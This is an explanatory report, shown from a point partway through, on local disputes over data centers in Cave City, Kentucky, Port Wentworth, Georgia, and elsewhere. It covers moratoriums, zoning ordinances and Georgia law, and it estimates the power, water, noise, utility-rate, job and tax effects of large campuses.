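That day both sides agreed to combine the lawsuits and deal with the annexation first. KIA's attorney, Brandon Murley, argued that if the city had no jurisdiction over the land, "that would resolve it". Aaron Smith, for the city, noted that his motion to dismiss the moratorium suit was still pending but accepted that starting with the annexation made practical sense. Alexander told them that he would decide only whether the city and the commission had followed the law, and that the case was "not a referendum" on whether Cave City should have a data center,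 Brown reported.

The order suits KIA if it expects to win on the cemetery, because it would then not need to prove a vested right. Otherwise it helps the city, because the moratorium stays in force while the parties argue over a 1902 deed. If that takes until May 2027, the moratorium may expire before anyone rules on it. The judge would then have to decide whether KIA's application is subject to whatever rules the council has adopted by then.

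The next court date was November 23. Alexander had said in August that he would not hold "any kind of major hearing" then, and no report of the session had appeared by early December.

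## What did Port Wentworth residents ask for, and what did the city do?

Residents asked Port Wentworth's council for a 180-day moratorium on data centers so it could improve the zoning rules it had passed in December 2025. The council heard them on May 21, 2026, but did not vote. No moratorium, rule change or data center application has been reported since. Because Port Wentworth already had data center rules, unlike Cave City when it passed its moratorium, residents had to persuade the council that those rules were inadequate.

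### How the rules passed in four weeks

The data center ordinance first came before the council on November 20, 2025, when then-Mayor Gary Norton and three council members added it to the agenda at the last minute and held the first reading, Savannah Morning News (2026) reported on June 15. The planning commission took up the draft on December 15. About 30 residents came to City Hall mid-afternoon. Roughly half of them spoke, all against data centers, according to The Current (2025). Jeff Beauvais of One Hundred Miles, a coastal advocacy group, complained that the full text had been available only since the previous Friday. One commissioner recused himself because he had consulted for two municipalities that were looking at data centers. The other seven all voted to advise the council against the ordinance.

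Three days later the council adopted it 4–1. Mayor Pro Tem Gabrielle Nelson recused herself, and ArtLise Alston-Cone voted no. Alston-Cone had moved to postpone the decision until February or March, but nobody seconded the motion, according to the City of Port Wentworth's *Regular City Council Minutes* (2026). By then the text had gone through three rounds of amendments, each adding safeguards, according to Savannah Morning News. But the City of Port Wentworth's *Regular City Council Agenda Packet* (2025) for that evening still contained the original draft, so residents who used it to prepare had read an outdated version.

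It was Norton's last meeting with votes on the agenda. His successor, Tracy Saunders, had attended the planning commission hearing as mayor-elect and welcomed the commission's advice. The six other council members who heard the petition in May had all been on the council in December, and four of them had voted for the ordinance.

### What the rules allow

The draft sent to the planning commission, in the City of Port Wentworth's *PC Agenda Packet* (2025), made data centers a permitted use in the industrial zone and kept them out of the three commercial zones. Nothing in the December minutes suggests that the revision changed this. An owner of industrial land therefore does not need a special use permit (the city's term for approval of a conditional use) for a data center, although one is required for an outdoor storage yard. The same agenda included two requests for permits to store construction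 materials off Highway 30.

The council can also expand the industrial zone. On the night it adopted the data center rules, it rezoned about 97 acres from residential to industrial for that storage project. The owners had not proposed a data center, but the new rules would presumably allow one there if it met the setbacks.

In Port Wentworth, a permitted use can still come before the council. In July 2026 the agenda included a concept site plan for a small building with shops and apartments, and the developer had first held a required neighborhood meeting. A data center would probably go through the same steps, which would give neighbors more notice than in places where staff alone issue the permits. But the City of Port Wentworth's *Zoning District Regulation* describes a permitted use as "authorized by-right", so the council would find it hard to refuse a plan that met every written rule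 just because residents opposed it.

The draft required 500 feet between a data center building and land zoned residential, or 300 feet if a major road lay between them. City Manager Steve Davis pointed out that the usual setback in industrial zones was only 75 to 100 feet. The 500-foot requirement is half the distance in Cave City's rejected draft and a third of what Bowling Green requires. The draft measured the distance to the buildings that house the computers, and its wording did not clearly apply the 500 feet to generators and cooling units, which often stand outside.

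The draft before the council addressed noise by limiting generator use to emergencies and a monthly daytime test of 15 to 30 minutes. Neither the draft nor Davis's summary of the final version includes a decibel limit, and the generator rule doesn't cover cooling equipment, which runs all day.

The draft required developers to provide information about water and power but did not cap their use. With the concept plan, a developer had to submit engineering plans for cooling and official confirmation that the utilities could supply enough electricity and water. It also had to complete the paperwork for a Development of Regional Impact review, Georgia's process for examining large projects that could affect neighboring communities, even if the state did not require a review. Under these rules, a 500-megawatt campus could qualify if the utilities agreed to serve it. Davis told planning commissioners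 that a data center would use surface water rather than groundwater because the city cannot drill new wells, but the draft did not make this a requirement.

The final ordinance is longer than the draft. The motion to adopt it corrected a population figure in section G2, and the draft had no section G. The additions may have closed some of the draft's gaps. But Alston-Cone had the revised version and still thought it needed separate rules for different sizes of data center, limits on resource use and clearer buffers. She said she was not opposed to data centers.

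### Did the rules give the city control or invite developers?

City attorney Scott Robichaux told the planning commission that the ordinance did not approve any data center and would give the city "reasonable rules" if a developer turned up. The zoning code supports his argument. When an owner proposes a use that the code does not list, the zoning administrator applies the rules for the most similar listed use. An administrator who thought a data center resembled a warehouse could have allowed one 100 feet from a residential zone with no cooling plan. Planners in Cave City faced a similar problem.

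The same part of the code also supports the residents' case. If the administrator had found no similar use, the developer would have needed a text amendment, which the council could have rejected. The ordinance removed that possibility for every industrial parcel in the city.

Its supporters also argued for data centers themselves, not just for defining the term. Norton told the council that a data center could help keep residents' taxes and utility rates down. Davis listed benefits for the power grid and property values and said that data centers bring much less truck traffic than warehouses. Councilman Mark Stephens, who had worked in and around data centers, dismissed much of what he saw on social media as misinformation. They may have been right about some of this, but residents listening could reasonably conclude that the city wanted a data center.

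The council could have defined data centers and still required a special use permit for each one. DeKalb County, in metropolitan Atlanta, was working on rules like that, according to WABE's *DeKalb County considering regulations on data centers*. Its plan combined minimum standards with a special land use permit, which would let officials demand more of a particular project. Port Wentworth adopted only the standards. DeKalb Commissioner LaDena Bolton made much the same argument as Robichaux, that a county refusing all data centers will lose in court and then have no say over them. That argument is a good reason to have rules, but it does not explain why Port Wentworth's council made data centers a permitted use.

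Beauvais also thought the ordinance was too permissive. One Hundred Miles handed out a flyer that named four Georgia counties with stricter requirements (Lumpkin, Forsyth, Bartow and Douglas) and five that had paused data centers while studying them. Some residents wanted to go further, including Debbie Wiley, who asked the city to ban data centers outright.

### The petition and the May 21 meeting

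Patrick Donovan, one of the planning commissioners who had voted against the ordinance, led the petition. He is a real estate agent, and after the December vote he invited city officials onto his YouTube channel about Savannah. By his account, Stephens and two other council members, Shawn Randerwala and Thomas Barbee, told him they would look into stronger language, so he "backed off". All three had voted for the ordinance, and with Alston-Cone they would have made a majority of the six-member council. Donovan told Savannah Morning News that when he asked again two months later, Saunders said the city was not looking into it, because people had made a "big ruckus" and then gone quiet. The newspaper did not include her account of the conversation.

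The City of Port Wentworth minutes for May 21 list five public comments. Debra Puckett spoke about a new program, and David Dilly thanked the city. A speaker listed as "Patrick Donivan" then presented a "petition for temporary moratorium". Puckett spoke again, about a data center moratorium, and Beauvais spoke on the same topic. The minutes record only the topics, not what anyone argued or whether a council member replied.

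"Donivan" is almost certainly a misspelling of Donovan. Three weeks later, Savannah Morning News reported that the planning commissioner was leading the petition and planned to present it at every council meeting.

The May 21 agenda had no item on data centers. The council voted that evening on a hazard plan, a road-widening agreement, the rezoning of 2.73 acres for offices, and new traffic rules. No member moved to take up the petition. In November, the council had been willing to add data centers to its agenda at the last minute, so a late request was not necessarily an obstacle.

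According to Savannah Morning News, the petition asked for a 180-day moratorium while the city kept working on the ordinance's wording. Donovan also planned to read the council a list of amendments. On June 10, about 30 residents met downtown to plan how to collect more signatures. They had about 300 and wanted between 2,000 and 5,000. The Current put the city's population at about 15,000, so 300 signatures would equal roughly 2 percent of the population and 5,000 would equal a third. Nobody has published a later count. Ginny Hines, who had tried to organize opponents in January, said the city had few places for people to gather. Some residents planned to stand outside grocery stores with the petition.

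Donovan did not hide his personal interest in the outcome. He sells houses in Rice Hope, a neighborhood across from an industrial park where he had heard a data center might go. He said he had been told of five possible sites, one in Port Wentworth and the others in Rincon and elsewhere in Effingham County, but he named no company. In December, Robichaux said the city had no signed agreement for a data center, although Davis told the council that Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon were all looking at the area.

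The council could have amended its ordinance without a moratorium. It had written and revised the first version in four weeks. But Georgia courts generally judge an application by the rules in force when the owner filed it, so a developer could have avoided the changes by filing before they passed. The risk was smaller than in Cave City because a developer would still have had to follow the December rules, but the petitioners' complaint was that those rules were too weak.

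### What the city did next

The City of Port Wentworth's *City Council Agenda Packet* (2026) for July 16, the latest city record checked, has no data center item. The council could have discussed the petition at its June 18 or June 25 meetings, or at one of the regular meetings scheduled for each month after July. However, no news report mentions a vote on a moratorium, a change to the December rules, or an application or approval for a data center in the city.

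The July agenda did include a moratorium on detention centers, which the council had first adopted unanimously on February 19, 2026. Curl (2026) reported that Robichaux called the measure "proactive" and said nobody had applied to open such a facility or asked about one. City staff were worried because warehouses elsewhere in Georgia had become detention facilities in connection with federal programs. Port Wentworth's code did not define that use, and staff wanted time to write a policy. The first moratorium was due to expire on July 31, and staff recommended extending it to October 31.

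Most of that reasoning would also apply to data centers. Developers were looking at the region, the use was new to the city, and one council member had already said that the rules did not protect residents. But by February the city had rules for data centers and none for detention centers, which is a fair reason to treat the two differently in 2026. It does not explain the council's approach in November 2025, when the code did not define data centers either. The council wrote data center rules in four weeks but gave itself more than five months to work on detention centers, and staff then asked for three more months.

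The council had already imposed a moratorium on rezoning land for housing, which it extended on December 18, the night it adopted the data center rules.

### What Georgia law requires

Georgia cities can adopt moratoriums without waiting for an application. Under the legal test as Port Wentworth understands it, set out in its detention center resolution, the city must show that the interests of the public generally, and not those of one group, require the measure. The means must also be reasonably necessary for the purpose and "not unduly oppressive upon individuals", wording that goes back to *Lawton v. Steele*, an 1894 US Supreme Court decision. The resolution adds that Georgia law allows moratoriums where "exigent circumstances" call for them. The city did not read this as requiring an emergency, since it had no detention center proposal to respond to.

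A 180-day data center moratorium would probably pass this test because the public interest is easy to state, the period is short, and industrial land would keep all its other uses. An owner could argue that the city already had rules and was merely giving in to a petition. The council could answer this better by naming the gaps in those rules that it meant to fill, as Alston-Cone had done in December.

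Georgia's Zoning Procedures Law requires a public hearing, with at least 15 days' published notice, before a local government makes a zoning decision such as a text amendment. Whether a moratorium counts as a zoning decision is open to argument, much as it is in KIA's lawsuit against Cave City. Savannah took the cautious route and put its *Public Hearing on Adoption of an Ordinance Imposing a Temporary Moratorium* (2026) on the agenda for August 27, ahead of the vote at the same meeting. Port Wentworth's July agenda listed the detention center extension as a resolution and announced no hearing on it. If the council ever adopts a data center moratorium, it would be safer to hold a hearing first, as Savannah did, because a developer with money at stake is much more likely to sue than a detention company that never applied.

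Kingsland, a city near the Florida line, adopted data center rules on March 9, 2026, and then considered suspending them for 90 days. According to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), staff had concluded that the rules needed more work and that the city might have skipped procedural steps before adopting them.

A permanent prohibition is riskier than a moratorium. DeKalb's commissioners and staff did not think they could legally make a moratorium permanent. But commissioners in Bulloch County, northwest of Savannah, voted 5–0 on May 5, 2026, to start work on a zoning amendment that would ban data centers, the Statesboro Herald (2026) reported. State lawmakers considered several data center bills in 2026, including one for a statewide moratorium, but passed no new rules, according to another Statesboro Herald (2026) article.

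### Moratoriums along the coast

While Port Wentworth left its rules alone, many of its neighbors stopped taking applications. Camden became the first county on the coast with a moratorium in April. Bulloch County, which is inland, had acted two months earlier, and three more governments in the Savannah area followed between June and September:

| Place | When it acted in 2026 | Length | What it covers |
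|---|---|---|---|
| Bulloch County | February | 90 days, later extended to December 31 | Data centers in the county |
| Garden City | June 15 | Six months | Applications, permits and licenses, but not rezonings |
| Savannah | August 27 | 155 days | Data centers of 10 megawatts or more, and conversion of industrial buildings of at least 200,000 square feet |
| Chatham County | September | 155 days | Large data centers on unincorporated land |

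Garden City borders Port Wentworth and is slightly smaller. Its council voted unanimously less than a week after Port Wentworth's petitioners met downtown, Savannah Morning News (2026) reported on June 19. Few residents attended the council meeting, and Beauvais was the only member of the public to comment, according to The Current GA. Liberty County also halted all data center permits and applications for 120 days, although no data center was underway there, according to Coastal Courier's *County approves 120-day moratorium on data centers*.

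The measures in Savannah and Chatham County followed OpenAI's announcement in July that it would build a data center campus in neighboring Effingham County. The campus is planned to have a capacity of 3.2 gigawatts, more than two and a half times that of the campus in the draft study for Cave City, according to *Warnock Visits Future OpenAI Data Center Site, Calls for Statewide Moratorium*, from the Office of Senator Raphael Warnock. Residents packed a county presentation on the project, and some called for a moratorium there too, the Effingham Herald reported. On August 28 Warnock called for a statewide moratorium and criticized the secrecy around the Effingham project, according to Nelson (2026), in *Warnock calls for data center moratorium in Georgia*. He would let individual projects go ahead once they met conditions on utility bills, transparency and pollution. As a US senator, he cannot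 impose a moratorium on Georgia himself.

Savannah's mayor, Van Johnson, said the city would "not be immune from that pressure" and had to be ready for the next proposals (Magtoto, 2026, *Savannah puts data centers on ice*). The City of Savannah's ordinance gave a more specific reason, citing developers' growing interest in converting warehouses and large industrial buildings. Port Wentworth has many such buildings, and Donovan told the planning commission that 28 percent of the city was industrial.

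None of these moratoriums applies in Port Wentworth. Chatham County's covers only land outside city limits, according to Direct Message News' *Chatham County, Georgia just moved to freeze new large-scale data centers* (2026). Bulloch County's has the same limit. It was still in effect on August 18, when the city council in Statesboro, the county seat, approved a zoning change for a proposed data center, according to Statesboro Herald's *Southeast Georgia confronts data center wave*.

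The moratoriums around Port Wentworth may make it more attractive to developers. A company that wants to build a data center near Savannah cannot currently apply for a large one in Savannah or one of any size in Garden City, but Port Wentworth has industrial land where the rules already permit one. There is no evidence that a developer has moved there for this reason, and the city's limited water supply might deter some. Still, the petitioners' argument for a pause was stronger in the fall than in May, before OpenAI had announced its campus and while Savannah was still taking applications. The council's last regular meeting of the year is on December 17.

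## How strong were the arguments about water, power, bills and jobs?

Opponents were right that a hyperscale data center uses an enormous amount of electricity and employs few people once it opens. Supporters had a good argument about tax revenue, as long as the local government doesn't give most of it away. Claims about water, noise and household bills were harder to judge because they depend on the data center's design and power contract, and no operator had presented either in Citrus County, Cave City or Port Wentworth.

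The best nearby comparison is Meta's data center in Gallatin, Tennessee, northeast of Nashville. It had been running for two years when WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, reported on its water use, staff and taxes in 2026. Its four buildings have nearly 1.7 million square feet, close to the 2 million in the draft study for Cave City. But Gallatin should need only about 300 megawatts of power when Meta finishes it, a quarter of the Cave City figure.

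### How much electricity would a 1.2-gigawatt campus use?

The 1,200-megawatt Cave City campus would be 15 times the size of the average data center that opened in 2025. Federal energy regulators' staff put that average at nearly 80 megawatts, Utility Dive reported. If the campus ran at full power all year, it would use about 10.5 terawatt-hours of electricity.

Real data centers use somewhat less than that. Their load factor (average demand divided by peak demand) is typically 80 to 90 percent, according to *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). For homes it is 30 to 40 percent. Some utilities assume 96 percent for new demand, which John Wilson of the consultancy Grid Strategies called "unrealistic" in Energy Central's *Some load forecasts using ‘unrealistically high load factors’*.

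| | Full load | 90% load factor | 80% load factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in a year | 10.5 TWh | 9.5 TWh | 8.4 TWh |
| Equivalent in average US homes | 1,015,000 | 914,000 | 812,000 |
| Equivalent in average Kentucky homes | 837,000 | 753,000 | 669,000 |
| Compared with all electricity sold in Kentucky in 2024 | 14% | 13% | 11% |

The household figures come from the US Energy Information Administration's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, and the state total comes from its *State Electricity Profiles* (2025). Kentucky homes use about a fifth more electricity than the national average, so the number of homes that would use as much as the campus is lower for Kentucky than for the country. Even at the lower load factor, the campus would use as much electricity as about a third of the state's homes.

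The residents' numbers were reasonable. The petition *Stop the construction of a data center in cave city, ky* equated 100 megawatts with the electricity use of 75,000 to 100,000 homes. A data center running at a full 100 megawatts would use as much electricity as about 85,000 American homes or 70,000 Kentucky homes.

Joe Hicks estimated from acreage that the Holder site would need 1,800 to 2,700 megawatts, or 2.3 to 3.5 megawatts an acre. The Cave City draft works out at about 2 megawatts an acre, and Meta's 900-acre site at Gallatin at only a third of a megawatt an acre. Hicks's range is possible for a densely built AI campus, but it is hard to estimate a site's power demand from its size before an operator applies for service.

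A comparison with homes also doesn't show whether the grid could supply a data center. Citrus County Commissioner Rebecca Bays said the county's grid could not supply an AI data center. The county has more than 1,500 megawatts of power plants, but they also serve customers elsewhere, and nobody had a specific load to study. In Cave City, about 600 of the 1,200 megawatts would have come from the two electric cooperatives. That is about four-fifths of the output of the 745-megawatt gas plant that East Kentucky Power Cooperative (EKPC) plans to build in Pulaski County (Tate, 2026, *Would data centers lower rates?*).

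EKPC's rules for data centers make a sudden power shortage unlikely. Under the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *Electronic Tariff Filing of East Kentucky Power Cooperative, Inc* (2025), an order approving those rules with changes, the cooperative may not start service until it has secured enough power for the customer. The rules could also complicate the Cave City plan, because they appear to bar a data center from running on its own power plant except in an emergency. The campus's gas plant would probably have to sell its power on the regional market instead of supplying the servers directly.

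### Could other customers end up paying?

A data center could raise or lower other customers' bills, depending on how much spare capacity the grid has and on the data center's contract. Many of a utility's costs are fixed, such as those of its power plants and lines. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a million megawatt-hours, which works out to $100 per megawatt-hour. A data center then doubles its sales, but the utility has to add plants and lines. If these cost $60 million a year, the fixed cost falls to $80 per megawatt-hour for everyone. If they cost $140 million a year, it rises to $120, unless the utility charges the data center for the difference.

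The other risk is that the utility builds for a customer who never arrives or soon leaves. The remaining customers may then have to pay for equipment that nobody needs. EPRI, the electric industry's research institute, lists canceled projects and closed facilities among the causes of higher prices.

A special tariff, which sets separate rates and terms for very large customers, is supposed to prevent both. It can require a minimum monthly payment whether or not the data center uses the power, a contract lasting many years, a deposit, and a fee for leaving early. Bertolacini and colleagues counted 25 utilities in 19 states with tariffs for data centers, most of them approved in 2024 and 2025.

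The study tested one modern tariff, Dominion Energy's in Virginia, on a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center. In the main case, the data center paid $37 million more over the life of the equipment than it cost to serve. With cheaper power sources, the surplus was $166 million. With more expensive ones, there was a shortfall of $92 million, so the tariff did not fully protect other customers. The shortfall is probably more telling than the surpluses, because CloudHQ, a data center developer, paid for the study and reviewed it before publication.

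For a big utility like Dominion, a $92 million shortfall would cost a typical household less than a dollar a year. EKPC has only about 570,000 customers. If its 600-megawatt share of the Cave City campus had the same shortfall per megawatt, the total would be about $550 million, or nearly $1,000 per customer over the life of the equipment. This figure is only an illustration because it applies Virginia costs to Kentucky, but it shows why a small cooperative needs a very good contract.

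Past data suggest that data centers have raised electricity prices less than many residents assumed. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) covers 2015 to 2024 and uses a statistical method meant to account for developers' preference for places with cheap power. It estimates that each 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered residential prices by about 0.4 percent. The researchers warned that supply shortages could reverse this effect. E3, the consultancy that tested the Dominion tariff, reports in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) that a Georgia Tech working paper found a small increase in prices in counties after their first data center arrived.

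The favorable results may apply least to Cave City. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also found that growing demand tended to hold prices down, but E3 notes that this was not true in PJM, the regional grid that includes EKPC. PJM holds auctions to make sure enough power plants will be available, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers. Between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26, the price in most of the region rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt-day, and E3 attributed part of the increase to growing demand, mainly from data centers. One cooperative's tariff can't shield its members from increases in the auction price. Florida and Georgia are outside PJM, so customers there do not face this risk.

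EKPC's tariff covers data centers of 15 megawatts or more with a load factor of at least 60 percent. It charges them all the costs of their service and requires a dedicated power source for those above 250 megawatts. The Kentucky Public Service Commission strengthened the tariff in October 2025 by raising the deposit from two months of bills to six. For a 600-megawatt customer, the deposit would be roughly $225 million at Kentucky's average electricity price, and less at an industrial rate. The commission also removed a cap on application fees that could have left other customers paying part of the cost.

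Three environmental and legal groups told the commission that this was not enough. They wanted the tariff itself to require payment for at least 90 percent of contracted demand, a minimum term of 15 years, and a dedicated power source for loads of 100 megawatts or more. The commission left most such terms to individual contracts. It must approve each contract, so it can reject a bad deal, but residents can't judge the protection until there is a contract to read.

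The cooperatives' promise that data centers "must pay their own way", which Wilson reported, also has an exception. *Data Centers*, by East Kentucky Power Cooperative (EKPC), says neighboring utilities may share the cost of some transmission upgrades under regional rules. EKPC does not promise lower bills either. Its rates manager, Jacob Watson, told regulators to expect "longer periods with lower increases", Tate reported. In *Utilities report as many as 30 data centers under discussion in Kentucky*, Niemeyer (2026) wrote that Byron Gary, an attorney for the Kentucky Resources Council, had not seen a firm study showing that new data centers would bring in more than they cost.

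Gallatin's experience supports the residents' suspicion about past rates. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies the Meta campus, created a separate data center rate in August 2026. Its chief financial officer, Tom Rice, expected data centers' bills to rise by about 10 percent, which would "align them with their costs". That implies data centers had been paying too little.

Florida's SB 484 requires utilities to protect other customers. Jenn Pellegrino, who spoke against the Citrus County moratorium, also relied on President Trump's ratepayer plan. The state law is the better safeguard if regulators enforce it, because the plan is a voluntary pledge, according to Local 10's *Uproar over data center boom could impact midterm elections* (2026).

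### How much water does cooling take?

Evaporative cooling removes the servers' heat by evaporating water, usually in a tower. Removing one megawatt of heat this way takes about 9,500 gallons a day, so a 100-megawatt data center that relied on it all year would evaporate nearly a million gallons a day.

A closed loop needs little new water, but the liquid in it still has to release its heat outdoors. Fans and chillers can do this with little water, but they use more electricity, especially on hot afternoons when demand on the grid is highest. A cooling tower can evaporate a lot of water even if the site has a closed loop. Deltona's offer to limit Holder to closed-loop cooling would have protected residents only if the wording ruled out evaporative cooling towers.

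A data center with a closed-loop system can still use a lot of water. Meta says its closed-loop system in Gallatin uses 80 percent less water than a typical data center, but utility records show the site used more than 53 million gallons in 2025, about 145,000 a day. Epoch AI's *Meta Gallatin* estimates, partly from satellite images, that the site's computing load is 87 megawatts. If that figure is about right for 2025, the site used about 1,700 gallons a day per megawatt.

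| Basis for the estimate | Gallons a day per megawatt | Gallons a day for 1,200 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporative cooling all year | 9,500 | 11.4 million |
| Meta's rate at Gallatin in 2025 | about 1,700 | about 2 million |
| Draft study for Cave City | 250 | 300,000 |

The draft study's figure is possible with dry cooling, but it is about a seventh of Meta's rate at a site that already has closed loops. Saving water this way would also use more electricity. If dry cooling raised the campus's demand by 5 percent, the campus would need another 60 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 Kentucky homes use.

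It is not clear whether the 300,000 gallons include water for the campus's gas plant. An efficient gas plant with a wet cooling tower typically evaporates about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour, so a 600-megawatt plant running constantly would need nearly 3 million gallons a day, though with dry cooling it would need very little. A developer's figure could be accurate for the server halls and still leave out most of the site's water use.

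Some opponents used worst-case figures. Debbie Wiley told Port Wentworth's planning commission that a large data center uses from hundreds of thousands to over a million gallons of water a day, which is a fair range for one with evaporative cooling. A GearJunkie article on Cave City mentioned up to 5 million gallons a day. Some very large sites could use that much, but the reported plans for Cave City called for far less.

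Even the low figure matters in a small place. Cave City's 2,400 residents use less than 200,000 gallons a day at home, assuming about 80 gallons per person. In Gallatin, which has 43,000 people, Meta uses only about 2 percent of the city's water. Gallatin's mayor, Paige Brown, says the city would never have agreed to serve the company if that had compromised other customers.

Port Wentworth has a state permit for 232,000 gallons of groundwater a day and uses about 200,000, according to The Current. It buys treated surface water from Savannah to meet the rest of its demand. City Manager Steve Davis said a data center could instead use about 200,000 gallons a day of treated wastewater. That would be enough for a site like Gallatin, but only about a fifth of what 100 megawatts of evaporative cooling needs. Resident LaRay Benton feared that a data center would take water the city needs for homes,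 shops and restaurants. Cooling with wastewater would largely prevent that, but the draft ordinance did not require it.

### Caves, springs and limestone

Cave City and Citrus County both sit on limestone, so pollution is a more serious concern there than in most places. Rainwater slowly dissolves the rock, leaving sinkholes, caves and underground streams. A fuel spill can run into a sinkhole and reach a spring miles away within days, whereas sand or clay would slow the water and filter some of it.

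A data center keeps diesel on site for its backup generators, and closed-loop cooling systems contain chemical additives. Runoff from roofs and parking lots collects in ponds, where new sinkholes can open. Double-walled tanks, lined ponds and a good site survey reduce these risks, but a warehouse or factory would need many of the same precautions.

Councilwoman Leticia Cline raised the area's caves and sinkholes as a reason to keep data centers out, WNKY reported. Her concern is well founded. In Horse Cave, the town next to Cave City, sewage and industrial waste polluted Hidden River Cave so badly that it closed to tourists for about 50 years from 1943. Mammoth Cave, the world's longest known cave system, has underground streams that support rare animals. Whether a spill on KIA's land would reach the national park depends on where the water beneath the site flows, which hydrologists can trace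 by putting harmless dye into sinkholes and testing for it at springs.

In Citrus County, the Floridan aquifer feeds household wells and the springs at Crystal River, where manatees shelter in the warm water in winter. Heavy pumping lowers the aquifer's pressure, so springs flow less, nearby wells can fail, and salt water can move inland near the coast. The springs discharge hundreds of millions of gallons a day, so a data center using one million would not dry them up. Pumping could harm neighbors' wells long before that, and every new user adds to what farms and towns already take. Holder's old mining pits were another reason for caution, because water in a deep pit passes through less ground before reaching the aquifer.

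The petition *Protect the Nature Coast* stated flatly that the project "would deplete our natural resources". Without a cooling design and a water source, nobody could know that, and Deltona could not rule it out. 352Today reported that residents criticized the lack of detailed plans for both water and power.

### What would the neighbors hear?

WPLN reported that two homeowners near the Gallatin campus described a low hum at night. One of them, Elizabeth Holmes, said it was "not very loud". Both found construction much worse. Holmes described a blast that shook the whole house and nearly knocked her over, and the other homeowner remembered brown dust thick enough to look like fog. Meta sent Holmes a $2,500 check in return for a promise not to sue, though the city's engineers had blamed a crack in the house on settling.

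Given these accounts, it is realistic to expect a constant hum. But WPLN's report gives no decibel readings, and two households' experiences aren't enough to predict what people would hear beside a larger campus with a gas plant.

Sound from a single small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Suppose a cooling unit produces 65 decibels at 100 feet, the buffer Deltona was willing to leave at Holder. The level would be about 51 decibels at Port Wentworth's 500 feet, 45 at the 1,000 feet in Cave City's rejected draft, and about 41 at Bowling Green's 1,500 feet. A quiet rural night may be around 30 decibels. Noise from long rows of equipment fades more slowly with distance than this rule predicts, and low-frequency sound passes through walls more easily than higher-frequency sound.

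An ordinance therefore needs a decibel limit at the neighbor's property line as well as a setback. The usual decibel scale gives little weight to low frequencies, so a hum can meet an ordinary limit and still keep someone awake. A separate limit for low-frequency sound would deal with that.

Patrick Donovan, the Port Wentworth planning commissioner and real estate agent, compared a data center's effect on home values to that of a jail or toxic waste dump. Neighbors in Gallatin counted about five homes sold since Meta arrived and three on the market, but without prices, these counts don't show whether home values fell.

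### Jobs and taxes

Deltona forecast 2,500 construction jobs, 825 company jobs and $105 million in property taxes at Holder, FOX 13 reported. The tax figure covered ten years and was based on typical industrial tenants, not a data center.

The 825 jobs are the weakest part of the forecast if a data center took most of the land. According to WPLN, a Meta spokesperson told WKU Public Radio that Gallatin has about 65 operational roles. *Facebook Plans $800 Million Facility Near Nashville* (Skates, 2020) reported a forecast of 100, and Brown still believed in 2026 that the workforce was above that. Holder would have needed more than 12 times Gallatin's staff to reach 825. Commissioner Jeff Kinnard's estimate of 100 to 150 operational jobs for a data center there was much more realistic. Factories and warehouses might provide 825 jobs if they were built instead of the data center.

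The draft study for Cave City assumed 360 direct jobs. Scaling up Gallatin's staff by floor space gives about 75, while scaling by Epoch AI's power estimate gives about 900. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* reports a promise of 1,000 operational jobs at Meta's planned 5-gigawatt campus. At that rate, a 1.2-gigawatt campus would have 240. The 360 figure is therefore plausible, but it would be dependable only if an operator made a binding commitment.

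The construction forecast is easier to believe. Nashville Parent reported that construction in Gallatin was expected to employ about 1,100 workers at its peak. The forecast for Louisiana is 7,500, and a large campus at Holder could have needed 2,500. However, those jobs end when construction ends, and many of the specialized workers might come from outside the county.

Ray Rafalowski told Port Wentworth's planning commission that data centers mostly create low-wage janitorial and maintenance jobs and bring residents "absolutely no benefit". The claim about jobs is doubtful because the operational staff include skilled technicians, and the claim of no benefit leaves out tax revenue. Brown says Meta is the largest source of revenue for the city and county.

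The receipts still look small beside the investment. Meta has put $1.5 billion into Gallatin and paid an estimated $1.8 million in local taxes in 2025, or about 0.12 percent. The city had approved tax breaks worth an estimated $19.5 million over 20 years. City Councilman Pascal Jouvence complained that the city had cut a fire truck from its budget, although records show that much of Meta's money went to the county's schools. Brown, who still defends the project, said of the tax deal, "I probably wouldn't agree to a PILOT." (PILOT stands for "payment in lieu of taxes".)

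By that standard, Deltona's figure of $10.5 million a year for Holder looks high, but it may be too low for a fully taxed hyperscale data center. At a property tax rate of 1.5 percent, for example, only $700 million of taxable property would raise that much. The revenue would vary as servers lost value and the owner replaced them. A county's revenue depends more on its tax deal than on the size of the building, and residents at Holder had no deal to examine.

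### The case for hosting a data center

Pellegrino argued that the moratorium would deprive Citrus County of investment, "hundreds of high-paying jobs" and new tax revenue, Costeines reported. Her advocacy group also backs Trump's ratepayer pledge, according to Bakich in *Defend Forgotten America Action Backs Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. Her argument about taxes is better than her argument about jobs, because a data center can pay a lot in taxes while adding few children to the schools and few trucks to the roads. Brown said Gallatin sought large investments with few employees because local companies already struggled to find workers.

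That could also suit Cave City, where the mayor wanted to rely less on tourism. A data center would give the city another source of revenue, but few jobs for people who now work in hotels and restaurants. If it also discouraged visitors, the city would have to weigh that loss against the tax revenue. Opponents offered no evidence that visitors would stay away, and the effect would depend heavily on whether people could see or hear the site.

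The best location is probably one that industry has already left or never filled. In northeastern Kentucky, the data center company TeraWulf chose an industrial park where a planned aluminum mill was never built. Boyd County's judge-executive, Eric Chaney, welcomed the use of a site that had been empty for 28 years. Deltona could make a similar argument for its existing 557 industrial acres, but not for the residential land it wanted to add.

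Landowners also have a legitimate interest in using or selling their property, particularly if they relied on its zoning when they bought it. A moratorium makes them wait while the public decides what it wants, and a buyer may go elsewhere. KIA had a stronger claim of this kind than Deltona, which was asking the county for new rights. The Engstroms, whose 20 acres lay among the Holder parcels, had property rights too, and could reasonably ask why Deltona should benefit from a rezoning that might reduce the value of their land.

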